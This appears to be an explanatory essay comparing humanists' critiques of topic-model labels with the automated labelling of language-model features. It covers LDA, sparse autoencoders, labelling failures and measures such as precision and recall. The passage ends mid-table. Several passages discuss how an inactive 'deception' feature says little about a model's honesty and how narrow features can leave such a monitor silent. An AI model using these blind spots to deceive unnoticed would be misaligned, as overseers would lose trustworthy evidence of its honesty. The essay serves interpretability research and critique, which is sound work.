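# Lessons from humanists' critiques of topic modelling for naming the components of neural networks

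## How topics and network features get their names

Topic modelling is a statistical method for summarising large collections of text. A program groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. A person then reads the most frequent words in each group and names the group, for example "genetics" or "whaling". Many scholars of literature and history adopted the method around 2012, and they have disagreed ever since about how far an argument about what texts mean can rely on these names.

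Researchers now name the components of neural networks in a similar way. A language model is a very large calculation, and parts of it produce high numbers on some passages of text and low numbers on others. Someone, or more often another language model, reads the passages with the highest numbers and writes a short label, such as "deception" or "evaluation awareness". AI companies have begun to cite these labels in reports on the safety of their models. Whether the humanists' objections apply here too depends first on how each kind of name comes about.

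### What a topic model computes

In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), Blei, Ng and Jordan described LDA, the topic model that most later work uses. The model is based on an imaginary procedure for writing documents. Each topic is a list of every word in the vocabulary with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. The procedure first draws the proportions of the topics in a document from a Dirichlet distribution, which is the source of "Dirichlet" in the model's name. Then, for each word in the document, it picks a topic according to those proportions and a word according to that topic's probabilities.

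Weingart (2011), in *topic modeling and network analysis*, explained topic modelling to humanists as drawing words from bags. In the example, the writer of an article on digital humanities takes 22% of the words from a "digitization" bag, which holds 210 copies of "OCR", 157 of "TEI" and, mostly by accident, one or two of "cheese".

Nobody believes that documents come about like this. The recipe is useful because it yields a formula for how often each word should occur, and a program can compare the formula with real documents:

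p(w|d) = Σ_k θ_dk φ_kw

Here p(w|d) is the probability that a word picked at random from document d is w, θ_dk is the share of topic k in document d, φ_kw is the probability of word w in topic k, and Σ_k adds up the products over all topics. Suppose a document is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "ship" has a probability of 0.04 in A and 0.01 in B. Then p(ship|d) = 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.028 + 0.003 = 0.031, or about 31 words in every thousand. The probability that a single occurrence of "ship" in this document belongs to topic A is 0.028/0.031, or about 90%. This probability depends on the document's topic proportions, so the same word can belong to different topics in different documents.

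In practice the program has only the words, and it has to infer the topics and proportions that would make those words likely. It cannot compute an exact answer because, as Blei (2012) explained in *Probabilistic topic models*, the number of ways to assign millions of words to topics is exponentially large. Programs therefore approximate, and many do so by starting from a random assignment and revising it repeatedly.

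According to Blei's essay for humanists, *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, a topic model fits better when each topic concentrates its probability on few words and when each document draws on few topics, but improving one usually worsens the other. Words that keep appearing in the same documents therefore end up in the same topic. The researcher sets the number of topics beforehand, and the model ignores word order.

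Topics get their names only after the model has been fitted. Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science* and printed the fifteen most frequent words for some of them. One list contains "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes". Its heading, "Genetics", is printed in quotation marks and was not produced by the algorithm. The list headed "Disease" includes "malaria" and "tuberculosis", but also "new" and "united". Blei notes that the term "topic model" is itself retrospective, because the groups of words turned out to look like subjects in almost any collection. In a footnote to their more guarded 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues explained that they used the word "topics" to draw on intuitions about text, and that they made "no epistemological claims" about the things so named beyond their use in representing probabilities over sets of words.

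A topic can also have no subject. In *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, Goldstone and Underwood (2012) modelled 5,940 articles from PMLA, an American journal of literary studies. The most probable words of one topic were "che gli piu nel lo", ordinary Italian words that occur together whenever an article contains a long stretch of Italian. Goldstone and Underwood concluded that a topic is "neither more nor less than a pattern of co-occurring words".

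### Why humanists took up topic models

The historian Sharon Block and the computer scientist David Newman had applied topic modelling to an eighteenth-century newspaper by 2006. In *The Digital Humanities Contribution to Topic Modeling*, Meeks and Weingart date broader interest to 2010, when two blog posts circulated widely (one on a late eighteenth-century diary) and Blei and others taught the method at a summer institute in Los Angeles. MALLET, a free program, let scholars use the method without writing the statistical code themselves. A workshop in Maryland followed in November 2012, and then a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Humanities*, which Meeks and Weingart edited.

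Topic modelling appealed to humanists partly because it could handle large collections. Libraries had digitised far more than anyone could read, and the archive JSTOR offered word counts for whole runs of journals. Literary scholars already used the term "distant reading" for studying a large collection through computed summaries instead of reading its texts. The obvious method was to count single words, but this was frustrating. In *Words Alone*, the historian Benjamin Schmidt (2013) listed the problems: "bank" may mean a riverbank or the Bank of England, vocabulary changes over the decades, and in a collection of a few thousand documents many words are too rare to show a clear trend. A topic combines many words, and it separates the two senses of "bank" by the words that occur with each. Researchers also do not have to decide in advance what to look for, so a topic can reveal something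 that the accepted history of a field has missed.

Goldstone and Underwood's study of PMLA shows both that promise and the care it takes. One topic in Underwood's model, prominent in the middle of the twentieth century, has "structure", "pattern", "form", "unity" and "order" among its top words. Goldstone and Underwood found that the articles in which the topic was strongest did not fit the name "structuralism", which a historian of criticism would be tempted to give it. The top four dealt with symmetry, or tied literary patterns to Neoplatonism and Renaissance number symbolism, and Saussure, Lévi-Strauss and Frye, whom one would expect in structuralist writing, were absent from them. The vogue had also begun in the 1940s, a decade or more before the usual date for structuralism's spread in literary studies. If the topic had been named "structuralism", a chart of it would have seemed to show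 that the movement spread earlier than historians thought. A name like "talk of pattern and form" better describes what the chart shows, which is a habit of vocabulary that historians had not described.

Blei and the other computer scientists who built LDA wanted short descriptions of documents for tasks such as classification, summarisation and judging similarity. Blei later described a reader zooming in on a theme in a newspaper archive and following it to the original articles. Schmidt argued that people who browse this way need meaningful labels to choose what to read, but that a document filed under the wrong topic does them little harm, because they can see from the article that it doesn't belong and skip it.

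A scholar who plots a topic's frequency over a century and publishes the curve won't discover that the topic's label is wrong unless she goes back to the articles. Her claim is about whatever the label names, so if the label is wrong, the claim may fail entirely. Schmidt thought that scholars who treated topics as concepts were assuming that each topic is coherent and means the same thing everywhere.

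Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, describes the difference more generally. In commercial and technical settings, people can soon test a model's output. A company can see whether customers respond to a recommendation, and a chemist can try to make a molecule that a model proposes. In scholarship, the category is itself part of the result, and there is usually nothing outside the argument to check it against.

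People use the labels of neural network features both to browse and to support arguments. An engineer might use a label to find passages worth reading, while a company might cite an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of a model's honesty, an argument that depends on the label.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A neuron produces one activation by multiplying the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adding up the results and applying a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they observe.

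Naming neurons one at a time is the natural first step, but it works badly for many of them because a single neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Under the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which pairs of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but 10,000 make almost 50 million. However, when "cat" and "bread" come up together, all three neurons are active, which is also the pattern for "cat" and "chair". The code is therefore readable only when few concepts are present at a time.

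A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. Let x be the list of n activations at one point in the network. The SAE rewrites it as a weighted sum:

x ≈ x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b

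Each d_j is a direction, a list of n numbers that stays fixed after training. The strength of direction j for the current input is z_j, which is zero or positive, and b is a constant. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths from x. A feature is one unit of the SAE, made up of a direction and the inputs on which its strength is above zero. An SAE typically has 16 to 64 times as many directions as there are activations. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

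With that many directions available, countless different sums would reproduce x. Training selects among them by minimising a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, λ Σ_j |z_j|, adds up all the strengths, and λ sets their weight relative to the error. Suppose x is (2, 2) and three directions of length one are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Using (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strength 2 each reproduces x exactly, with a penalty of 4λ. The diagonal alone, at strength 2.83, reproduces x just as well with a penalty of 2.83λ, so training favours the single direction.

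Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active features instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) examined SAEs with 16,000 or more features, fewer than 60 of which are active at once.

Neither the SAE's loss nor LDA refers to meaning. Both methods look for an economical description of the data, and it is an extra assumption that the parts of that description will correspond to concepts. Researchers also disagree about how much the SAE adds. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that the neurons in one type of layer give as sparse a description as SAE features do, while Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes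 SAEs as a valuable tool. The choice between neurons and features changes little for naming, since both start out as a serial number with a record of activations.

### How a language model writes the label

No team can read hundreds of thousands of such records. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that just over 1,000 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or better and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

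Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features and published the code, which other groups have since used. It has three steps.

1. **Collect activations.** The researchers run the network over a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active on the sample, so there was nothing to label them from.
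2. **Write the label.** A language model, the "explainer", receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The prompt asks for a concise description of what the examples have in common. It adds: "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them."
3. **Score the label.** Another language model, the "scorer", receives the label and a fresh set of passages, and has to work out from the label alone where the feature is active.

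One feature in their paper was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. The scorer then had to distinguish such passages from others, including a fragment about frozen pizzas.

The choice of passages given to the explainer matters a good deal. Bills and colleagues' method, and much work after it, relied on the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues also drew passages from the whole range of activations.

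Step 3 has several versions. Bills and colleagues introduced one called simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation strength for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, with 1 for a perfect match. If the actual strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction missed the weaker activation.

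In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature was active, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, and 100 where it was not. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

Detection and fuzzing can score the same label differently, and the difference can show what the label leaves out. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, but its label is "the word 'the'". The label does well in fuzzing because the correct marks always fall on "the". It does badly in detection because nearly every English passage contains the word, and the label gives the scorer no way to pick out the legal ones. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, which cost at most a fifth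 as much as simulation.

They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That is respectable agreement, but the raters and the scorer were both judging how well a description fits a piece of text. OpenAI had already cautioned that a label of this kind is "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unusual text even if it scores highly.

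People have rarely tested topic names even this much. Shadrova observes that people who label a topic look at its first ten words or fewer, and Schmidt says that humanists who present a topic model usually offer the coherence of the top five words as evidence that the model is valid. Interpretability researchers do better on this point, since hardly anyone gives a colleague only a topic's name and asks her to pick out its documents.

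### The inference from list to meaning

In both fields the last step is an inference. These items rank highest, they share a theme, so the component stands for that theme. Written out in full, it needs more premises than the short form has:

- **Premise 1 (ranking).** These words or passages rank highest for this component.
- **Premise 2 (shared theme).** They have one theme in common, which the reader found in them and did not bring to them.
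- **Premise 3 (the rest of the list).** The lower-ranking items, which nobody read, have the same theme.
- **Premise 4 (other settings).** The theme stays the same in documents, periods and situations outside the sample.
- **Premise 5 (the right description).** The theme itself, and not something that merely accompanies it in the sample, is what puts these items at the top.
- **Conclusion.** The component stands for the theme.

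The program's output establishes only the ranking. Everything else is a judgement or a testable hypothesis. For example, testing detection on passages from all bands of strength provides evidence about premise 3, but little about premise 4 if the passages come from the same corpus as those used to choose the label. The Italian topic in PMLA shows how premise 5 can fail while the others look sound. A reader might name it "Italian literature", and the articles where it is strongest, including ones on Pirandello and Guicciardini, would seem to support the name. But an article in English about Pirandello would contain few of the topic's words, because the topic reflects the language of the text.

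"Stands for" is also ambiguous, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates two readings. On the observational reading, a neuron stands for a concept if it is active on every input that refers to the concept and on no others. On the causal reading, the neuron mediates the concept, so changing its activation changes what the network does with the concept.

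For a topic only the observational reading makes sense, because the documents already exist and altering a probability in the model does nothing to them. A network feature can stand for something in either sense, and people who use labels to explain a model's behaviour generally have the causal one in mind. Premises 1 to 5 do not reach that far, even if every one of them is true. The causal reading requires another:

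- **Premise 6 (use).** The network's later calculations depend on the component in the way the label implies.

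## Labels taken from the top of the list

A topic or feature is coherent if the items it groups together have one thing in common. The top ten words or top twenty passages can show that the top of a list is coherent. Anyone who names the whole component after them also assumes premise 3, that the unread rest of the list has the same theme.

A label based on a component's top passages can fail in three ways. It can be wrong. Someone might name a feature "grief" because its top passages are about bereavement, when it is really active on the word "loss", including in company accounts. It can be partial, as when a feature labelled "trout" is active on every kind of fish. Or the component might be a mixture of unrelated things, such as trout and tax law. A better label would fix the first two problems, but a mixture has no good short label, so researchers can only list its parts or fit a new model.

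Coherence also depends on the kind of description one accepts. The words "trout" and "trousers" have unrelated meanings, but both begin with "trou". A component that responds to those four letters is coherent, but a label about fish would be wrong.

### Schmidt's ships' logs

In *Words Alone*, Schmidt fitted a topic model to ships' logbooks to see what the top of a list leaves out. Matthew Maury collected the logbooks from American ships in the nineteenth century, and climatologists later digitised them. Schmidt treated each voyage as a text and each day's position, rounded to a tenth of a degree, as a word, so a ship docked in Boston for two days would produce the same word twice. About 11,000 voyages yielded some 600,000 words. As in ordinary language, a few words were very common and most were rare.

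With nine topics, much of the result made sense. The model separated routes towards the American east coast from routes away from it, for example. But topic 4 combined shipping between the east coast and England with whaling in the western Pacific, which had little to do with it. Schmidt marked the ten most frequent positions of each topic in red on a map, as the equivalent of a top-word list. Seven of topic 4's ten belonged to the Atlantic route, and none lay in the whaling grounds. Schmidt might have named the topic "transatlantic shipping" from the list alone. A historian who then used the topic to count Atlantic voyages would have included Pacific whalers in the count.

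For other topics, labels based on the top ten positions would have described only part of the topic. The top ten positions in topic 6 suggested the Gulf of Mexico, but the whole topic stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro. The top ten in topic 3 clustered in the Strait of Malacca, while the whole topic followed the full course of ships returning from Calcutta and Bombay.

Part of the reason may be how ships move. A ship that stays in port for thirty days adds the same word thirty times, while a ship that spends them cruising a whaling ground may add thirty different words once each. Whaling could therefore make up much of a topic without any single position in the Pacific reaching the top ten. Schmidt thought something similar happens in language, where the most common words are not necessarily the ones that carry the meaning.

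The mistake in topic 4 is obvious on a map, which shows every position at once. The map's layout doesn't depend on the topic model, so a reader can check the grouping against geography. A word list shows only ten words out of thousands, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between "whale" and "invoice". Readers are also good at finding connections between words. Schmidt imagined noticing both halves of topic 4 and working out a story about how Atlantic trade and Pacific whaling depended on each other. That story looks absurd next to the map, but a reader with only a list of words could mistake it for an insight. Distance on the map isn't conclusive, though, because, as Schmidt acknowledged, a topic that picked out water as opposed to land would cover the globe and still be coherent.

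In *How not to topic model*, a blog post about the article, Schmidt (2013) described the maps as a "limit case", an extreme test of LDA. Positions at sea are not language, topic models do better on words, and other settings might have improved the result. According to his *Code Appendix for "Words Alone"*, Schmidt tried several numbers of topics and reported the results for nine and twenty-five. The model with twenty-five topics had separate ones for the major whaling grounds, so part of the trouble probably came from asking for only nine. Computer scientists also knew about "chimera" topics like this one and had published ways to find them automatically, although most humanists were not using them. The experiment proves that a topic can be a mixture even when the top of its list looks coherent, but it doesn't show how often that happens with text. For text, Schmidt relied on a different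 check, splitting topics by date.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a related problem in BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a coherent list and labelled the neuron with confidence.

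Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten for 80% of the 25 neurons sampled and for 82% of random directions, which are combinations of neurons with randomly chosen weights. They found one in only 14% of the random sets of sentences. Across four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

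Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, and sentences that lie close together in that space tend to be alike. The sentences in a collection that are farthest along any given direction often lie close together, so they share a theme that may have little to do with the neuron. The researchers also found some real patterns, in which particular words became steadily more or less common along a direction in all four collections.

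The study used an old model, neurons instead of SAE features, and a single activation for each sentence, so its percentages can't be applied to current labels. But the mechanism it describes is a good reason to doubt that a theme shared by the items at the top of a list must belong to the component.

### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested the kind of labels researchers use today. They worked with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of Llama's 32 layers. A language model had written the labels. They ran short texts through Llama and looked at which words activated which features.

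One feature in layer 18 has the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on the German and Japanese versions of the same passage. The researchers then wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics up to a cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse, and the activation rose at every step. The label would do for most purposes, although the feature did not activate on "ristretto" or "crema" and did activate on a fragment of "coffee" in a string of random letters.

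A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee". It was active on "coffeeshop" but also on "coffin", and it was not active on the coffee terms in a passage about a café that mentions espresso, cappuccinos and coffee itself. Ronge and colleagues concluded that it responds to the token "coff". Llama has a token for the whole word "coffee", so "coff" turns up mainly in words that the model splits, and the feature is inactive on most mentions of coffee. The component is coherent, but its label is wrong. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

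The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is probably incomplete. The feature was active on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, which the label covers, but also on a sentence about a photographer adjusting the camera to get the right exposure for a sunset. It seems to respond to the word "exposure" in any sense, and the labelling model may have been given few passages about cameras. Ronge and colleagues did not determine whether the label was wrong or the feature combines several concepts.

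Some other mismatches are stranger. A feature labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens, so hardly any of the text that activated it can have been about the climate. Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five coffee features with slightly different labels, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active one for only two of the five sets.

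These examples were all selected, so they don't show whether one label in five is this bad or one in five hundred. Ronge and colleagues lacked the resources for a representative sample, but they argued that even a few easily found failures should cause concern if a method is meant for safety-critical uses. That is a good reason to check any single label before relying on it. Automated labelling can also get such cases right, as when it labelled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

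A list of unrelated passages does not prove a mixture either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a name that its automated label does not contain. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons in language models have one main job. If this is right, true mixtures are rarer than researchers used to believe, and wrong or partial labels are the more common problem.

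### Precision and recall

The feature that was active on coffins had two kinds of error, each with a standard measure. Precision is the percentage of passages activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the percentage of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. A feature "stands for" coffee in the observational sense only if both are 100%.

An invented corpus of 100,000 passages includes 600 about coffee. A feature is active on 1,000 of the passages. The 20 with the strongest activation are all about coffee, so the feature gets the label "coffee", but only 300 of the 1,000 are about coffee.

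| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

- Precision among the top 20: 20/20 = 100%
- Precision overall: 300/1,000 = 30%
- Recall: 300/600 = 50%

Strong activation does go with coffee in this example. If the two were unrelated, the chance that all of the top 20 passages would be about coffee would be roughly 0.3 to the 20th power, or about one in 29 billion. But only 280 of the remaining 980 passages are about coffee, and a person who reads just the top 20 can't know that. Paulo and colleagues' detection test would expose the problem, because it draws passages from every band of strength.

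The three percentages don't show what kind of failure this is. If the other 700 passages are about tea and cocoa, the label is partial and "hot drinks" would be better. If they contain coffins and coffers, the label is wrong. If they are about football and tax law, the feature is a mixture. Finding out requires a close reading of those passages in context.

The errors matter more for some uses of the feature than for others. When the feature is active, the probability that a passage is about coffee rises from 0.6% to 30%, so the feature is very helpful for browsing. When it is inactive, the probability falls only to 0.3% (300 out of 99,000), so inactivity is weak evidence that a passage is not about coffee.

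The same goes for a "deception" feature that stays inactive while a model works. The argument that the model was honest depends on the feature's recall, and the top-activating passages contain no information about recall because the feature is active on all of them. To measure recall, researchers have to start from cases of deception found in some other way.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated something close to recall for many features. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Because the method doesn't use labels, a badly worded label cannot lower the result.

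Of 1,347 features in the open model Gemma 2 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, all but 82 (about 6%) were active on more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. To check that the failures were not due to flaws in the new passages, the researchers showed people 62 passages that had not activated a feature. The judges found 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

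The 6% figure probably makes SAE features as a whole look better than they are. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that were rarely active and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of the passages that had activated them. They noted that this may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became larger. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one. For example, a "math" feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature. Similarly, a general "deception" feature could stay inactive on a forged invoice if the SAE also had a feature for forgery.

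Components that researchers choose partly by their top passages can still make useful detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

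### Whether the strongest activations matter most

A defender of top-activating passages can reply that counting passages is misleading, because weak activations contribute less. By the SAE's formula, a feature at strength 10 contributes ten times as much to the sum as the same feature at strength 1. In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter therefore proposed weighting passages by activation. The commenter agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum alone, and added that removing small activations damages the model's predictions, but less than removing large ones.

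Weighting the passages by strength can change coffee's share a good deal. Suppose the 300 coffee passages in the example have an average strength of 8 and the other 700 an average of 1. Coffee then accounts for 2,400 of a total of 3,100, or 77%, and the label looks reasonable. If the others average 4, coffee's share is 2,400 out of 5,200, or 46%. Whether weighting supports the label therefore depends on counts and average strengths that the top 20 passages don't show.

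Labelling a neuron from the images that activate it most also assumes that the strength of activation is a good measure of effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how much the network's answers changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of its effect on average. That is seven or eight times the effect of an average image for each one, but even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of the total effect.

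The weaker activations also sometimes had a different subject. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals at lower levels, so a label based on its top images would have missed the dogs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a similar result for image networks, where masking lower activations changed the predictions about as much as masking the highest ones.

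Recent work on language models is more favourable to the reply. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In one model from the Qwen family, they kept 320 of the 4,096 available neurons in each layer, or 7.8%, and the prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and tested 23 open models, which often had to keep a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, although the number of neurons went up.

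These results suggest that researchers can ignore many weak activations, but they don't justify reading only the top passages, because the experiments compare different neurons on the same token, while a label describes one neuron across all tokens. If a model keeps 7.8% of its neurons on every token, the average neuron is kept on 7.8% of the tokens where it is available. In a sample of a million such tokens, that is 78,000 activations that may matter, but a labelling model typically reads only a few dozen passages. Rare uses are easy to miss in such a small selection. For instance, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes.

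The strongest activation is not always the most informative. Ronge and colleagues found features that activated most strongly on the marker that opens every text, sometimes far more strongly than on any ordinary word. One of these features has a label about weight loss, which describes its weaker activations but not its strongest one.

The reply holds, then, when someone has measured a component's effect and found most of it in the range that the label describes. It also holds if a claim is only about strong activations. A monitoring team might set a threshold that counts the coffee feature as active only when it activates at least as strongly as in its top 20 passages. Every alarm would be correct, but recall would drop from 50% to about 3% (20 out of 600). With a similar threshold for a "deception" feature, the team could have more confidence in an alarm but could conclude almost nothing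 from the absence of one.

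## Whether a label keeps its meaning in a new setting

A topic or feature is stable if it means the same thing wherever it appears. Schmidt writes in *Words Alone* that when a stable topic makes up the same share of two kinds of document, it means essentially the same thing in both.

A topic can be unstable in three ways. It may group different things in different documents, periods or languages. It may disappear when someone runs the same method on the same data again. Or it may exist only because the researcher asked for 150 topics rather than 100. Features of a neural network can be unstable in the same ways. A chart of one topic over a century depends mainly on the topic grouping the same things in each period. Someone who says that a network "has" a feature for deception also assumes that another sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have found it.

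### Schmidt's test on PMLA

Scholars often chart topics over time, but LDA assumes that the probability of each word in a topic, φ_kw, stays the same. "Telegraph" is therefore as probable in a given topic in 1990 as in 1890. However, the program also assigns each occurrence of each word to a topic, so scholars can count which words it assigned to a topic in each period.

Schmidt did this for PMLA, the literary journal that Goldstone and Underwood had modelled. He took the 3,500 longest articles, about half of their collection, and fitted 125 topics with MALLET's default settings. He then sorted the words assigned to each topic by year of publication, split them in half, and ranked the words in each half separately.

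One topic had the top words "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers". Schmidt thought a reader might take it to be about education and nationalism in the late nineteenth-century United States. The half before the topic's median year, 1959, began "grant state bs ba teachers language" and seemed to be about land-grant colleges, which were founded with gifts of federal land. The later half began "twain language mark clemens foreign" and was clearly about Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens. "BS" and "BA", presumably the degrees, were the third and fourth most common words in the earlier half but the 115th and 570th in the later one. Coincidences may have helped join the two subjects. Twain helped publish the autobiography of Ulysses Grant, and the program ignored capital letters, so "grant" could refer to either Ulysses Grant or a grant of land.

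Schmidt chose this topic as one of the worst of about 70 in English, though he said it was far from unique. He also plotted the twelve topics whose top words changed most. One of them looked like "Jewish fiction". Before 1994 it consisted largely of Joyce's *Ulysses* and Russian novelists, and afterwards it had much more to do with the Arab world. A historian who trusted the label might have looked for the date when the journal's political sympathies shifted.

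A random sample of twelve topics gives a fairer picture. Schmidt found that these topics looked better but showed some of the same patterns. An Italian topic, for example, was weighted toward the British Museum before 1924 and toward Dante and Petrarch afterward. He did not say how many topics were unstable, and he acknowledged that default settings and messy data had surely worsened the results. Two halves of any topic will also differ somewhat by chance. Comparing random halves would have shown how much, although chance is unlikely to explain a fall from fourth place to 570th.

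This happens partly because language changes and the topics cannot. The model has to assign new vocabulary to some topic, so either a topic is confined to a few decades or its contents drift. Schmidt followed the word "represent" and its variants through the model. They fell mostly into three topics before 1960, into one about criticism and meaning in the 1960s and 1970s, and into "language narrative text trans" from 1980. Schmidt suspected that this last topic was just "generic 1980s literary language". If so, it peaks in the 1980s by definition, and a chart of it would not show that interest in representation rose.

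### Reading the model as a whole

Goldstone and Underwood distrusted single topics for a different reason. A word can be prominent in several topics at once, so their Italian topic may have declined because a second topic replaced it rather than because PMLA printed less Italian. They concluded that interpreters need to survey a topic model as a whole.

Goldstone and Underwood had each fitted several models. Repeated runs with the same number of topics differed only slightly, but changing the number could produce very different-looking results. Underwood's "structure" topic came from a model with 150 topics and has no exact counterpart in Goldstone's model with 100. The topic was strongest in a letter to the editor about the structure of *Wuthering Heights*. Goldstone's model assigns 24% of that letter to a topic beginning "time experience reality", 13% to one about novels and 12% to one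 about readers and interpretation. Goldstone and Underwood considered neither version wrong. They compared the two models to one jigsaw puzzle cut into 100 or 150 pieces, where no two pieces match but the picture is the same.

This argument supports some findings better than others. Both models show the language of evidence and documentation declining after the Second World War, even though they cover different years and came from different programs, which is good evidence of a change in PMLA itself. Only one model has a separate "structure" topic, so the shape of that topic's curve depends partly on how Underwood divided the material into topics. Surveying the whole model also doesn't reveal whether a topic's contents change partway through the period. Schmidt agreed that a single topic can be too small a unit, but he added that it can also be too big and that scholars should break it down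 into its words.

### Features in other languages and tasks

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether feature labels hold across languages and scripts. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The tested features had labels about subject matter and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

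| Version of the sentence | Miss rate, layer 16 | Miss rate, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
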